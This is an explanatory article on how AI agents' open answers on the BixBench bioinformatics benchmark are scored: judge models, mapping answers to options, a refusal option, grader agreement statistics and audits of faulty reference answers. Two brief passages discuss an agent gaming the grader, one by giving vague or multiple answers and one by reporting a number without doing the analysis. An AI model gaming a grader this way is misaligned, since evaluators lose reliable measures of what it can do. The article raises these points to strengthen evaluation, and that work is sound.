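# Converting AI agents' open answers to multiple choice: how answer options and an "insufficient information" choice change measured accuracy

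## From an agent's work to a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers use benchmarks to compare language models and track progress. In many older benchmarks, the model reads a question and picks one of four or five given answers, as in a school exam. Agent benchmarks have longer tasks. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, for example by running code on data, before it answers. Its final answer is often an open answer, which is a number or a sentence in its own words, written without seeing any options.

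The direct way to score an agent's open answer is to compare it with the reference answer, which the benchmark's creators consider correct. Some benchmarks also convert the open answer to multiple choice, using a second language model to read it and pick the listed option it corresponds to. The two methods can give quite different scores. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, ran their own agent on BixBench, a test of agents that analyse biological data. They reported 48.8% accuracy when a model compared the open answers with the reference answers, and 64.4% when a second model had to match the same answers to listed options.

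### Why authors write options at all

A line of code can grade a multiple-choice answer by checking whether the chosen option is the correct one, and anyone who repeats the check gets the same result. Open answers are harder to grade because a person or a model has to decide whether they agree with the reference answer. If the reference answer is 42%, for example, an agent may write "42.5%", "0.425", "170 of 400 genes" or "a little over two fifths". Healey, Byrum and colleagues (2025) made a similar point about tests for bias in language models, writing that fixed choices suit reproducible testing at scale and that free responses are far harder to evaluate.

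Multiple choice is convenient, but an agent can get a question right by luck. The accuracy expected from picking options at random, called the chance level, is 25% with four options. Adding a fifth option for declining to answer lowers it to 20%, as *CoRefine* (2026), a paper on a method for making language models revise their answers, notes in its use of BixBench. An open question whose answer is a percentage to one decimal place has a chance level close to zero. Multiple choice also differs from the actual job, because a biologist who gives an agent a dataset does not have four candidate results ready, one of them correct. For this reason, Weidener and colleagues consider open answers the closest approximation to real analysis.

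Several groups have looked for a cheap and unambiguous way to grade answers without options. *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) counts the removal of multiple-choice questions among its fixes to LAB-Bench, an earlier test of practical skills in biology research. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) asks agents for whole result files, which a program compares with the files from a published study. This avoids disputes over wording, but the task has to prescribe the method of analysis, because an agent that chose a different and equally valid method would produce a different file and lose the points. BLADE, as Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes it, assesses the process as well as the result by checking whether a model takes analysis steps similar to those of a human scientist.

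BixBench took a middle course: its authors meant the questions for open answers and wrote options for them anyway.

### How BixBench works

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, and its partner ScienceMachine released BixBench in March 2025. BixBench tests agents on bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. The field suits such a test because the work needs no laboratory, so an agent that can run code has, in principle, everything a human analyst has.

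The benchmark is made up of data bundles that FutureHouse calls capsules. According to *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025), each capsule starts from a real analysis by a working bioinformatician. The team recruited these experts through professional networks and research institutions, and also wrote directly to researchers who had published relevant papers. A capsule contains a research question or hypothesis, the input data, the code of the original analysis, a short summary of the results, and a true-or-false verdict on the hypothesis.

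To create the benchmark's questions, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, the analysis from each capsule and prompted it to draft several questions with multiple-choice options. Human analysts then reviewed the drafts and could approve, reject or edit each one. After that, a language model filtered out duplicates. The finished set had three to eight questions per capsule, each with one correct option and several distractors, or wrong options.

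Rodriques and colleagues describe the analysts' task as judging whether the questions were appropriate, and mention no separate check of the distractors. A reviewer who checks only that a question is sensible and its answer is right may well pass one whose distractors are implausibly far from the correct answer, or so close that a small difference in method leads to one of them. These flaws matter when the options are used later, but they don't affect open questions, which don't use the distractors.

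The agent receives a question and the capsule's data, but not the original code or results. Its task varies, but *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which documents a later agent, describes the general steps: inspect the files, understand or run analysis code, carry out the statistics, and report a concrete result such as a number, a gene, a pathway or a count of variants. The agent usually works in a notebook, a document made up of a sequence of cells containing code, its output and comments. Edison Scientific's *Introducing Edison Analysis* describes an agent developed from FutureHouse's earlier one. This agent adds and edits cells in Python, R or Bash until it can answer, and a person can read every step afterwards. For the 2025 tests, FutureHouse installed the necessary bioinformatics packages in advance so that the agent would not fail just because software was missing.

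When the agent has finished, there is a notebook and an open answer. BixBench defines three ways of scoring them.

- Open answer. A judge model, which is a language model that decides whether an open answer is correct, compares the answer with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. There is no partial credit.
- Multiple choice with a refusal option. A mapping model, which is a second language model, reads the agent's answer (in the original procedure the notebook as well) and picks the option it corresponds to. One of the options is a phrase such as "insufficient information". This is the refusal option. It declines to answer the question, and has nothing to do with a model's refusal of harmful requests.
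- Forced choice. The mapping model does the same job without the refusal option, so it must pick one of the substantive answers.

In all three, accuracy is the number of questions marked correct divided by the total number of questions. In the question-by-question results that Weidener and colleagues published, picking the refusal option scores zero, the same as picking a distractor.

### One question, scored three ways

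Weidener and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about two strains of bacteria. Strain 97 lacks one gene that the bacteria use to signal to each other, and strain 99 lacks two. The question is what percentage of the genes differentially expressed in strain 97 are also differentially expressed in strain 99. A gene is differentially expressed in a strain if its activity there differs from its activity in the unmodified bacterium by more than chance would explain.

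To answer, the agent loads a table that lists how much RNA each gene produced in each sample. It runs a statistical comparison of strain 97 with the unmodified strain and keeps the genes that pass a threshold; call this set A. It does the same for strain 99 and gets set B. The answer is the share of A that also lies in B:

percentage = 100 × |A ∩ B| / |A|

Suppose A has 400 genes and 170 of them are also in B. The agent then writes "42.5%", perhaps with a sentence about the threshold it used. Suppose also that the reference answer is 35% and the options are 12%, 35%, 58% and 81%. The 42.5% is the answer in Weidener and colleagues' example, and the other numbers are invented.

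In open-answer scoring, the judge model compares "42.5%" with "35%" and marks the agent's answer wrong because the numbers differ. It gives the same mark whether the agent made a real mistake or used a slightly different threshold from the analyst who wrote the original code.

With a refusal option, the mapping model receives the agent's answer, "42.5%", and five choices: the four percentages and "insufficient information". None of the percentages matches, so a mapping model that avoids guessing will pick "insufficient information". The agent again gets no credit, although it never wrote that the information was insufficient.

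Forced choice removes the "insufficient information" option, so the mapping model must pick one of the four percentages. The closest to 42.5% is 35%, which is 7.5 points away, while 58% is 15.5 points away. If the model picks by distance, it chooses 35%, and the agent's answer is scored as correct even though the judge model had marked the same number wrong.

Replacing the distractor 58% with 45% makes 45% the nearest option to 42.5%, so the forced choice comes out wrong, even though neither the agent's work nor the reference answer has changed. If the agent had written "35%", it would have passed all three ways of scoring with either list. So the choice of procedure matters most for answers that miss the reference answer, which can be most of the answers from a weak agent or to a badly specified question.

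### The scores of 2025 and the versions of the test

At launch, FutureHouse tested two models inside the same agent framework. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the 296 open questions correctly (about 50), and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 9% correctly (about 27). In multiple choice, both scored near chance, a little above it when forced to choose and below it when they had a refusal option. Rodriques and colleagues also found that the models had trouble with plots. Performance rose moderately when the prompt told the agent not to produce images, so it had to work from the numbers.

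These figures are out of date. By August 2026, Koch and colleagues were asking agents to reproduce entire published studies. Each study was a chain of analyses comparable to single BixBench tasks. The best model reproduced 48% of the required result files closely enough to preserve their biological meaning.

Three versions of BixBench are in circulation, so comparing a later score with the 17% requires knowing which version was used. The launch version had 296 questions in 53 capsules, while version 1.5 has only 205 questions in 54 capsules. Weidener and colleagues, who used version 1.5, give examples of the dropped questions. Two came from a capsule about small RNA molecules in the blood of patients with a muscle disease. One asked how many of the molecules remain significant after a particular statistical correction, and the other asked about the effect of including two specific samples.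 Their score of 48.8% corresponds to 100 correct answers out of 205. Part of the difference between 17% and 48.8% may therefore come from the change of questions, but the two percentages alone do not show how much.

The smallest version is BixBench-Verified-50. Phylo, a company that sells an agent called Biomni Lab, made it after examining why agents failed on the full benchmark. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) distinguishes failures of the agent from failures of the test. Some questions omitted details that the answer depended on, such as whether "benign" gene variants include those labelled "likely benign". Some reference answers were wrong, in certain cases because the original analysis had used normalised data in a program designed for raw counts. Phylo sampled questions from the full set, removed some, reworded others, corrected several reference answers, and had domain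 experts review the result.

Every agent that Phylo tested scored much higher on these 50 questions than on the full set. Biomni Lab rose from 52.2% to 88.7%, Edison Analysis from 42.4% to 78.0%, Claude Code, a general coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from 39.5% to 65.3%, and an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK on GPT-5.2 from 38.5% to 61.3%. Phylo has an interest in a test on which its own product, Biomni Lab, leads, but Biomni Lab also led on the full set, and its competitors gained 23 to 36 points from the same revision. Changing the version of a test can thus move a score more than switching from open answers to forced choice did for Weidener and colleagues' agent.

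The scoring method is often harder to find out than the version. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, a post by another company that sells an agent, says it is "very unclear which metric users of the benchmark have been reporting". It also says that each entrant had to write its own implementation of the procedure because there was no portable, working code. Mirror Physics' own score of 92.0% on the 50 questions comes from forced choice with a majority vote over five runs. Edison Scientific reported 46% for its agent on BixBench without stating the scoring method in its text, but Weidener and colleagues list that figure among the forced-choice results.

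### Who sees the options

"Multiple choice" can also mean two different arrangements. In one, the agent sees the options, such as "12%, 35%, 58% or 81%", along with the question, before or during its work, and they can influence that work. An agent that computes 42.5% and doesn't find it among the options has reason to suspect an error. It can then try another threshold, get 35% and stop there. It can also rule out implausible values without analysing anything. Because the options are part of the task, a higher score may reflect a different analysis.

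In the other arrangement, only the mapping model receives the options, after the agent's notebook and open answer are fixed. Any difference between the multiple-choice and open-answer scores must therefore come from how strict the judge model is, how the mapping model interprets the answer, or which distractors are in the list.

BixBench belongs to this second kind. Weidener and colleagues state that a separate model makes the choice in a second stage, but a reader of the launch announcement could easily mistake the benchmark for the first kind. In the announcement, Rodriques and colleagues wrote that they "provided multiple-choice options for each question" without naming the model that received them, and they interpreted the low scores with a refusal option as a sign of the tested models' tendency to decline.

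Other evaluations using the same questions have shown the options directly to the model under test. *CoRefine* gives the model only the question and the options, without data or tools, so the test measures what the model already knows about bioinformatics and how well it reasons. The paper attributes the gap between its baseline accuracies and the original ones to this difference. Its results and those of the agent pipeline are both labelled "multiple choice" BixBench results, but they measure different abilities.

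The published records show that the mapping model's choice can differ greatly from what the agent wrote. Version 1.5 contains a stricter variant of the strain question, which counts only genes shared by strains 97 and 99 and by no other strain. The reference answer is 10.6%, and the distractors are 0.9%, 29.8% and 31.8%. Weidener and colleagues' agent wrongly answered 48.9%. When a refusal option was available, the mapping model recorded "insufficient information" even though the agent had given a number. In forced choice it picked 29.8%, although 31.8% was nearer to the agent's answer.

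## Grading the open answer against a reference

BixBench's baseline for measuring the effect of answer options is the share of open answers that a grader marks correct. The grader may accept a wrong answer or reject one that a competent biologist would defend, and either error changes the apparent effect of the options.

### Strings, ranges and judge models

BixBench uses three kinds of grader. The simplest is a string match, which compares the agent's answer with the reference character by character. This suits answers with a single accepted spelling, but it rejects synonyms. For example, it marks WAF1 wrong if the reference answer is CDKN1A, although both names refer to the same gene.

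A range check is also a program. It accepts any number between a lower and an upper limit, so that rounding doesn't cost the agent a point. Whoever sets the limits has to decide how large a difference is harmless. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, allowed less than 1% in their own grading instructions and defined the error as

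relative error = |answer − reference| / mean of answer and reference

With a reference answer of 35%, this rule accepts answers between about 34.7% and 35.3%. An answer of 42.5% has a relative error of 19% and fails.

The third grader is the judge model, which can recognise that "0.35" and "35%" are the same share, or that WAF1 is CDKN1A.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading of BixBench's 205 questions as a mix of judge model, string match and range check. The subset BixBench-Verified-50 assigns one of these graders to each question. K-Dense, a company that tested its own agent on the subset, reported 18 of 20 questions right under the judge model and 15 of 17 under the string match, which leaves 13 questions for the range check. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which has agents work with simulated researchers, also uses each question's own grader.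 Weidener and colleagues, however, had a judge model grade every open answer. Two published open-answer scores can therefore differ simply because the graders differ.

How much an answer's format matters depends on the grader. One question asks for the difference in median "treeness", a statistic of evolutionary trees, between fungi and animals. Phylo's reviewers added an instruction to report a decimal proportion, not a percentage. Tu and colleagues call the addition arguably unnecessary because the judge model for this question accepts both formats. Under a string match, an agent with the correct answer could have lost the point without that instruction.

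### Judging with and without the reference answer

People use the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" for two different tasks. Chandak and colleagues separate them. Let Q be the question, R the agent's answer, a the reference answer, and A_Q the set of all correct answers to Q. A judge without a reference answer has to decide whether

R ∈ A_Q

which means whether R is among the correct answers. A judge with a reference answer has to decide whether

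R ≡ a, given Q

which means whether R and a are equivalent in the context of the question. Chandak and colleagues call this second task answer matching.

In the question about the two bacterial strains, a judge with the reference answer only has to compare two percentages. Without it, the judge would have to do the agent's entire task of working out from the RNA data how many genes the strains share.

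For some tasks, matching an answer to a reference is harder than checking the answer directly. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a program can quickly check an answer for a loop, but deciding whether two large networks have the same structure is much harder. In biology, many different pairs of primers, the short DNA strands that mark where copying starts, can copy the same stretch of DNA, so one reference pair is a poor standard for judging the others. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* reviewed 91 answers to sequence questions from LABBench2 by hand and marked 63 correct. For the design questions, it accepted any sequence that met the biological constraints in the question, whether or not the sequence matched the reference.

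### Scott's pi

Chandak and colleagues compared graders by how often each one gave the same mark as a trusted grader. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with the truth 70% of the time. Guessing also inflates the percentage, so a grader that can assess 60% of the answers and flips a coin for the rest will reach about 80% agreement.

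Scott's pi corrects for agreement by chance. If Po is the observed share of answers on which two graders agree, and Pe is the share expected by chance, then

π = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe = ((p + q) / 2)² + (1 − (p + q) / 2)²

where p and q are the shares of answers that each grader marks correct. Perfect agreement gives a pi of 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0. For the grader that marks everything correct, p is 0.7 and q is 1, so Pe is 0.745 and pi is −0.18. For the coin-flipping grader, if half of the answers are correct, Pe is 0.5 and pi is 0.6.

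Chandak and colleagues chose pi over Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. For the same observed agreement, kappa rises as the two graders' overall pass rates move apart, so a grader that is too lenient or too strict can get a higher kappa.

### Agreement with the true grade in mathematics

The first experiment used the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics dataset. The answers are numbers or formulas, so a rule-based program can determine whether a response is correct. Chandak and colleagues measured how well several methods reproduced the program's grades for the answers of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

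| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model checks each option separately | 0.43 |
| The tested model picks from all the options (ordinary multiple choice) | 0.26 |
| The most probable option counts as the tested model's choice | 0.07 |

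For this task, access to the reference answer mattered far more than the size of the grader. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters, almost 400 times as many as the small Qwen3 model, but it graded worse than the Qwen3 model when it didn't have the reference answer and about as well when it did.

When the tested model checks the options separately, it sees one at a time and calls it true or false. It gets credit only if it accepts the correct option and rejects all the others. This produced an estimated accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. The two methods are not interchangeable despite their similar averages. At these pass rates, a pi of 0.43 means that separate checking gave the wrong mark for about 28% of the questions, with errors in the two directions nearly cancelling out in the average.

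In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were questions that the model got right with the options and wrong without them. This is partly because a model can sometimes guess the correct option from the list alone.

The 0.26 from the MATH experiment does not apply to BixBench's multiple-choice scores. It compares two attempts at the same problem, because the tested model answered again after seeing the options, whereas BixBench's agents answer only once. The figures for judge models are more relevant because BixBench's open-answer grading also compares a fixed answer with a reference.

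### Agreement with human graders

Most questions have answers in words, which no simple program can grade. For these, Chandak and colleagues used two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions from many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions. They removed the options, had models answer in their own words, and used the correct option as the reference answer.

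Many of the questions, such as "Which of the following options is correct?", made no sense without their options. The researchers had a language model rate how well each MMLU-Pro question could stand alone, and kept about 5,500 based on the ratings. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and divided them among four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. All four models answered every GPQA-Diamond question, giving 792 answers.

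Two of the paper's authors then graded the answers independently, with web search and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, where they had four answers to grade. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. The analysis included only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both criteria.

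On these questions, recent versions of DeepSeek and Llama, when given the reference answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B, a small model, came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and ordinary multiple choice did worse still. More than 80% of the errors made by the strongest judges without the reference came from accepting wrong answers.

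These results support the use of judge models with reference answers, but the selection of questions limits how widely they apply. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a unique answer, and state that their results do not apply to questions with several correct answers. The selection also favoured subjects with numerical answers and left fewer questions from law, psychology and history. The human graders compared each answer with the reference, so the experiment tested whether models recognise a match and assumed that the reference was correct.

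The experiment also didn't test whether a model could game the judge, for instance by giving a vague answer or listing several. The judge's instructions allowed an answer to contain more than the reference, including "additional possible correct answers", so the judge might accept "35% or 42.5%, depending on the threshold". Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting scores on a format that is harder to manipulate, such as multiple choice. A high score from the judge without a high score on the other format would then be a reason for suspicion.

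### Defensible answers that miss the reference

BixBench contains many questions of the kind that Chandak and colleagues removed. Its reference answers come from one analyst's notebook, and an analyst makes dozens of choices that a short question doesn't mention. Weidener and colleagues discuss such underspecified questions from a capsule labelled Bix-30.

The most extensive check is the audit in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, which covers all 205 questions. For each question, the team's own agent opened the capsule and collected evidence from its files. It then compared the reproduced results with the reference answer and with the literal wording of the question. Finally, it recorded a verdict, the type of error, the evidence and its confidence. Checking the wording matters because a notebook can reproduce the reference answer exactly and still answer a different question from the one the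 agent received.

The team traced the disagreements between agents and reference answers to five sources:

- Some questions leave out a necessary choice. In one table of gene variants, the same variant takes up several rows for the same sample because it has several annotations. A question about the number of "variants" doesn't say whether to count rows or distinct variants.
- Some notebooks don't match their questions. One question asks about the severity of COVID-19 in a study of BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine. The notebook takes each participant's most severe adverse event of any kind, including reactions at the injection site.
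- Software and databases change. Some questions ask which biological pathways are over-represented in a list of genes, and different versions of the tools rank the pathways differently.
- Some data files are wrong. A file of chromosome lengths labelled as zebra finch is identical to the one for the jackdaw, so an analysis can run without any error message and mix two species.
- Agents make ordinary mistakes. In a table of protein measurements, the protein ENO1 differs greatly between tumour and normal tissue, but the difference is not significant after correction for multiple tests. An agent that reports it as significant is wrong.

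A judge model marks the answer wrong in all five cases.

One question involves comparing microRNAs, which are small RNA molecules, in blood serum, but it doesn't specify how to process the measurements. The original study scaled each sample by the average measurement of the microRNAs detected in it, while the reference notebook processed the measurements differently. The two procedures can produce different lists of significant microRNAs, so an agent that followed the published study could lose the point for not guessing what the notebook did.

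Based on the audit, the team modified 67 questions. In a re-test, its agent, running on GPT-5.5, answered 46 of them (69%) correctly. The report gives no score for the same agent and model on the original wording, so the gain from the revision is unknown. The team also used the audit to write instructions for its agent, including notes on conventions that particular BixBench tasks require. An agent with such notes can score higher on open answers because it has been given the conventions of the reference notebooks, so its baseline is hard to compare with that of an agent without them.

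In Phylo's revision of 50 questions, Tu and colleagues (four of the six are affiliated with Phylo) identified 24 separate issues behind the changes to 17 revised questions. In 21 of these, the question lacked a detail or was ambiguous. The other three were errors in the reference analysis, such as classifying FAM138A, a gene that produces no protein, as protein-coding. For 13 of the 17 questions, the reviewers kept the reference answer and changed only the wording, because the original question did not give the agent enough information to reach that answer.

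Question bix-61-q2, for example, asks for sequencing depth, the average number of DNA reads that cover a position in a genome. The original wording didn't specify whether to average over the entire genome or only the regions the reads covered. If reads cover 4 million of a genome's 5 million positions at an average depth of 50, the average over the whole genome is 40. An agent could therefore do every step correctly and still not match the reference answer.

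Reviewers don't always agree on whether the question or the agent is at fault. DepMap, a database of how strongly cancer cells depend on each gene, gives more negative scores to genes the cells need more. Some analysts reverse the sign so that a higher number means a stronger dependency, which also turns a positive correlation with the score into a negative one. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* treats the choice of sign as an ambiguity in the question, while Phylo lists misreading essentiality scores among the agents' real gaps in biological knowledge. Which view is right depends on the question's wording. A biologist should know how to interpret the sign if the question asks how much the cells need a gene, but both signs are defensible if it asks about "the score" without saying which version.

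The revised subset still has unresolved cases. In one, the reference program removes two samples that aren't mentioned in the question. All five language models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors flagged this, but Phylo's experts had not noted it. Tu and colleagues think the original analyst probably had a methodological reason for the removal, but an agent would have no access to that reason.

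Automated audits can find many such problems cheaply, but not reliably enough to replace experts. Together, the five models exactly identified 20 of the 24 issues, and the best single model found 13. A second auditing program, from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), found 15 (62.5%). One of the five models, GPT-5.4, also flagged seven cases in which the judge model's instructions were tied to one way of doing the analysis and would lead it to reject valid alternatives. The other four models flagged no such cases, so these seven are only possible faults for a human reviewer to check.

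Other fields also have this problem. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. After the corrections, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been faulty.

### How a strict baseline enlarges the gain from options

Wrongly rejected answers lower the open-answer score but not necessarily the multiple-choice score. As in the example of the two bacterial strains, forced choice can turn a near miss into a correct answer. If the near miss was defensible, the open answer should already have earned the point, and a difference caused by grading looks like an effect of the options.

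Take 100 questions with invented numbers. The judge model marks 50 open answers correct and 50 wrong. Of the 50 that it rejects, 15 are defensible and 35 are real mistakes. In forced choice, the mapping model assigns the correct option to all 50 accepted answers, to 12 of the 15 defensible ones and to 7 of the 35 mistakes. The results are:

open-answer score = 50

forced-choice score = 50 + 12 + 7 = 69

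The options appear to add 19 points, raising the score from 50 on open answers to 69 on forced choice. If a better grader accepted the 15 defensible answers, the open-answer score would rise to 65 and the gain would shrink to 4 points, even though the agent's answers and the options were the same.

The size of this effect depends on how far the defensible answers are from the reference. If an agent counts rows where the notebook counted distinct variants, its number may be several times too large and lead it to choose a distractor. The agent then loses the point in both formats, so the gain from adding options is unaffected. Unlike a strict judge, a lenient one that accepts real mistakes raises the open-answer score and makes the options look less helpful. The same can happen when an agent reaches the reference number by chance through a bad analysis.

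Weidener and colleagues' agent answered 100 of 205 questions correctly with open answers and 132 in forced choice. The totals don't show how many of the extra 32 came from correcting grading errors and how many from luck. To find out, someone would have to review the rejected open answers and decide which were defensible.

### Grading files by program

In BixBench3, Koch and colleagues use a program rather than a judge model to compare the agent's result files with the published ones. The type of file determines which of four measures the program uses.

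For lists of genes or samples, the program calculates the F1 score. If A is the agent's list and B the published one, then

F1 = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the agent lists 400 genes, the study lists 380, and 351 appear in both, F1 is 0.90. Missing and extra genes both lower the score. Similar scores measure whether cells have the right type labels and whether genome regions overlap with the published ones.

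For numerical values, the program uses Lin's concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

Here x stands for the agent's values and y for the published values. Ordinary correlation only measures whether the two rise and fall together along a straight line. If an agent's values were all twice the published ones, the ordinary correlation would be 1, but Lin's coefficient would be at most 0.8.

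The program multiplies the measures that apply to a file, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.80. This is strict, because a file with three measures of 0.92 each scores 0.78 and fails. To set the threshold, experts rated 25 files from 1 to 5 by how well they preserved the biological meaning of the original. Files rated 4 or 5 had an average score of 0.80, which became the threshold. Unless these files all had the same score, some scored below the average, so the threshold probably fails some files that the experts considered good enough.

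A program also gives missing, empty and unreadable files a score of zero. Claude Opus 5 did well on most tasks, but it formatted some files incorrectly in three of the 20 tasks, which lowered its overall score to 0.41. As with a string match, the score partly measures whether the agent followed the required format.

The greater drawback is that the prompt has to prescribe the original study's method, including its tools, parameters, comparisons and filtering rules. In the microRNA example, the prompt would tell the agent how to scale the samples, which removes the ambiguity but means the agent is no longer tested on that decision. Koch and colleagues accept that BixBench3 measures whether agents can carry out a prescribed analysis, not whether they can choose one. Errors in the published studies also remain, because the program treats the published files as correct.

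*Bioinfoysis Technical Report* proposes that future benchmarks separate two kinds of task. Tasks that require an exact reproduction would fix the input files, software versions, databases and random seeds. Tasks that test scientific judgement would define the biological target and the minimum statistical requirements, and list acceptable alternatives to the reference analysis. Specialists from several fields would settle the cases that no program could resolve, which would make the second kind much more expensive to grade.

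## How a second model turns free text into an option

A judge model receives the reference answer, while a mapping model receives it only as one unmarked option among several.

### The procedure step by step

Once the agent has finished, the program that runs the benchmark goes through four steps for each question:

1. It collects the inputs, which are the agent's open answer, the options and, in some versions, the question or the agent's notebook.
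2. It inserts them into a fixed prompt that instructs the mapping model to pick the option that best matches the answer.
3. It reads the mapping model's reply, which has to follow a set format, such as a single letter. Developers call this constrained output. It spares them from having to interpret a second piece of free text.
4. It compares the letter with the answer key and records 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

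The answer key isn't used until step 4, so the mapping model can't leniently favour the correct option, as a judge model can. But if the mapping model has to return a listed option, it can only pick the closest one, even when none matches the answer, whereas a judge model can reject the answer.

### From matching letters to matching meaning

If a model sees the options and replies with a letter, a program can extract the letter without a second model by searching the reply for a pattern such as "Answer: B". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which documents one company's tests of current language models, still lists this technique for two multiple-choice benchmarks, Global-MMLU-Lite and MMMU Pro. For open answers in a third benchmark, HLE-Diamond, the company uses a language model to check whether each answer equals the reference.

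Pattern matching is unreliable when a reply contains several option letters or none. Given "B looks plausible, but C is correct", a program that takes the first letter records B. Instead of the written reply, researchers can use the model's probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The score can then depend heavily on which tokens they compare. Wei, Chen and Luo (2024), in *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*, tested Vicuna-33B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model scored 80.2% when they compared only the option letters and 27.9% when they took the most probable token from its entire vocabulary, presumably because that token was often not an option letter.

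These techniques don't work when a model answers without seeing the options. Wei and colleagues wanted to score such answers because the option a model picks can differ from its open answer. When they asked LLaMA-2-Chat-13B for 1,224 divided by 9, it picked the option 135 but wrote 136 in its open answer. In their method, the tested model first answers a multiple-choice question without its options, and GPT-4 then picks the option closest in meaning to that answer.

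One evaluation of the method used 7,223 questions from MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge. It excluded questions that make little sense without options, such as those containing "which of the following". LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 54.0% when it picked from the options itself and 39.7% when GPT-4 mapped its open answers to the options.

Three months later, Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, also started from multiple-choice questions, but they kept only the correct option as a reference answer and had GPT-4 mark each open answer correct or incorrect. Such a judge model avoids the mapping problem because an answer that resembles a distractor is marked wrong. The method still needs questions that can be answered without seeing the options. Myrzakhan and colleagues used language models to filter for these and kept 7,784 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, close to the number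 Wei and colleagues kept with simpler rules.

### With the notebook or without it

In the original 2025 BixBench procedure, the mapping model receives the agent's notebook as well as the open answer and the options. Weidener and colleagues left out the notebook.

Their main reason was to keep differences between notebooks from affecting the choice of option. Two runs of an agent can end with the same answer but leave very different notebooks, with failed cells, abandoned attempts or pages of intermediate output. If a mapping model reads all of this, it may choose different options for the same final answer. They also wanted to follow the simpler procedure that other groups had been using.

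Giving the mapping model the agent's notebook can change the result in either direction. Suppose the options in the example of the two bacterial strains are 12%, 35%, 45% and 81%, and 35% is correct. The agent's notebook shows a 35% overlap at the threshold specified in the question. The agent then tries a looser threshold, gets 42.5%, and reports that number. A mapping model with the notebook can find the 35% and pick the correct option. Without the notebook, it has only the 42.5%, and the nearest option is 45%.

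Suppose the agent correctly reports 35%, but the last cell of its notebook shows 81% from an abandoned attempt. A mapping model given only the answer can match it exactly to the 35% option, but one given the notebook may mistake 81% for the final result.

Removing the notebook also removes the evidence that the agent did the work. An agent that writes "35%" without running any code gets the point from a mapping model that sees only the answer. With the notebook, the mapping model could at least detect that no analysis supports the number. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their score reflects how consistent the response is with an option more than whether the executed analysis supports that option, and they recommend treating the score as an auxiliary diagnostic.

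The answer-only variant is clearly better for measuring the effect of answer options because the judge model for open answers doesn't read the notebook either, so both scores rest on the same text. In the original procedure, the multiple-choice and open-answer scores may differ because of the options or because the mapping model had more evidence, and the scores alone can't separate these causes.

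The variants are also a poor basis for comparing agents. In their charts, Weidener and colleagues put their answer-only results next to the launch scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FutureHouse had obtained those scores with the notebook and on a larger set of questions. A lead of 20 points or more is unlikely to come from the mapping alone, but its exact size means little.

### How the mapping goes wrong

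Weidener and colleagues published the agent's answers, the options, and the mapping model's choices, so readers can check individual cases. The table shows eight forced choices, with the options in order of size.

| Question | Agent's answer | Options | Forced choice | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bix-57-q1: percentage of gaps in aligned sequences | 5.80% | 3.2; 4.8; 5.5; 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
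| bix-13-q4: percentage of genes that differ only in single mutants | 6.8% | 4.8%; 8.1%; 12.4%; 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| bix-13-q5: number of genes that differ only in single mutants | 436 | 89; 156; 397; 512 | 512 | 397 |
| bix-60-q1: average treeness of five trees, times 1,000 | Cannot be determined | 12; 19; 25; 33 | 12 | 19 |
| bix-10-q3: group of health workers with a significant difference | None | 1–50; 1–100; 51–100; over 100 patients | 1–50 | 1–50 |
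| bix-58-q1: identifier of the gene whose alignment shrank most | 1038775 | 1003258; 1014314; 1018517; 1065019 | 1018517 | 1014314 |
| bix-53-q4: number of pathways related to oxidative stress | 1 | 6.25E-07; 6.46E-05; 1.08E-04; 4.25E-04 | 4.25E-04 | 4.25E-04 |
| bix-54-q5: ratio of two strains at the largest colony area | 6.35:1 | 0.50–0.59; 0.70–0.79; 0.80–0.89; 0.90–0.99 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.90–0.99 |

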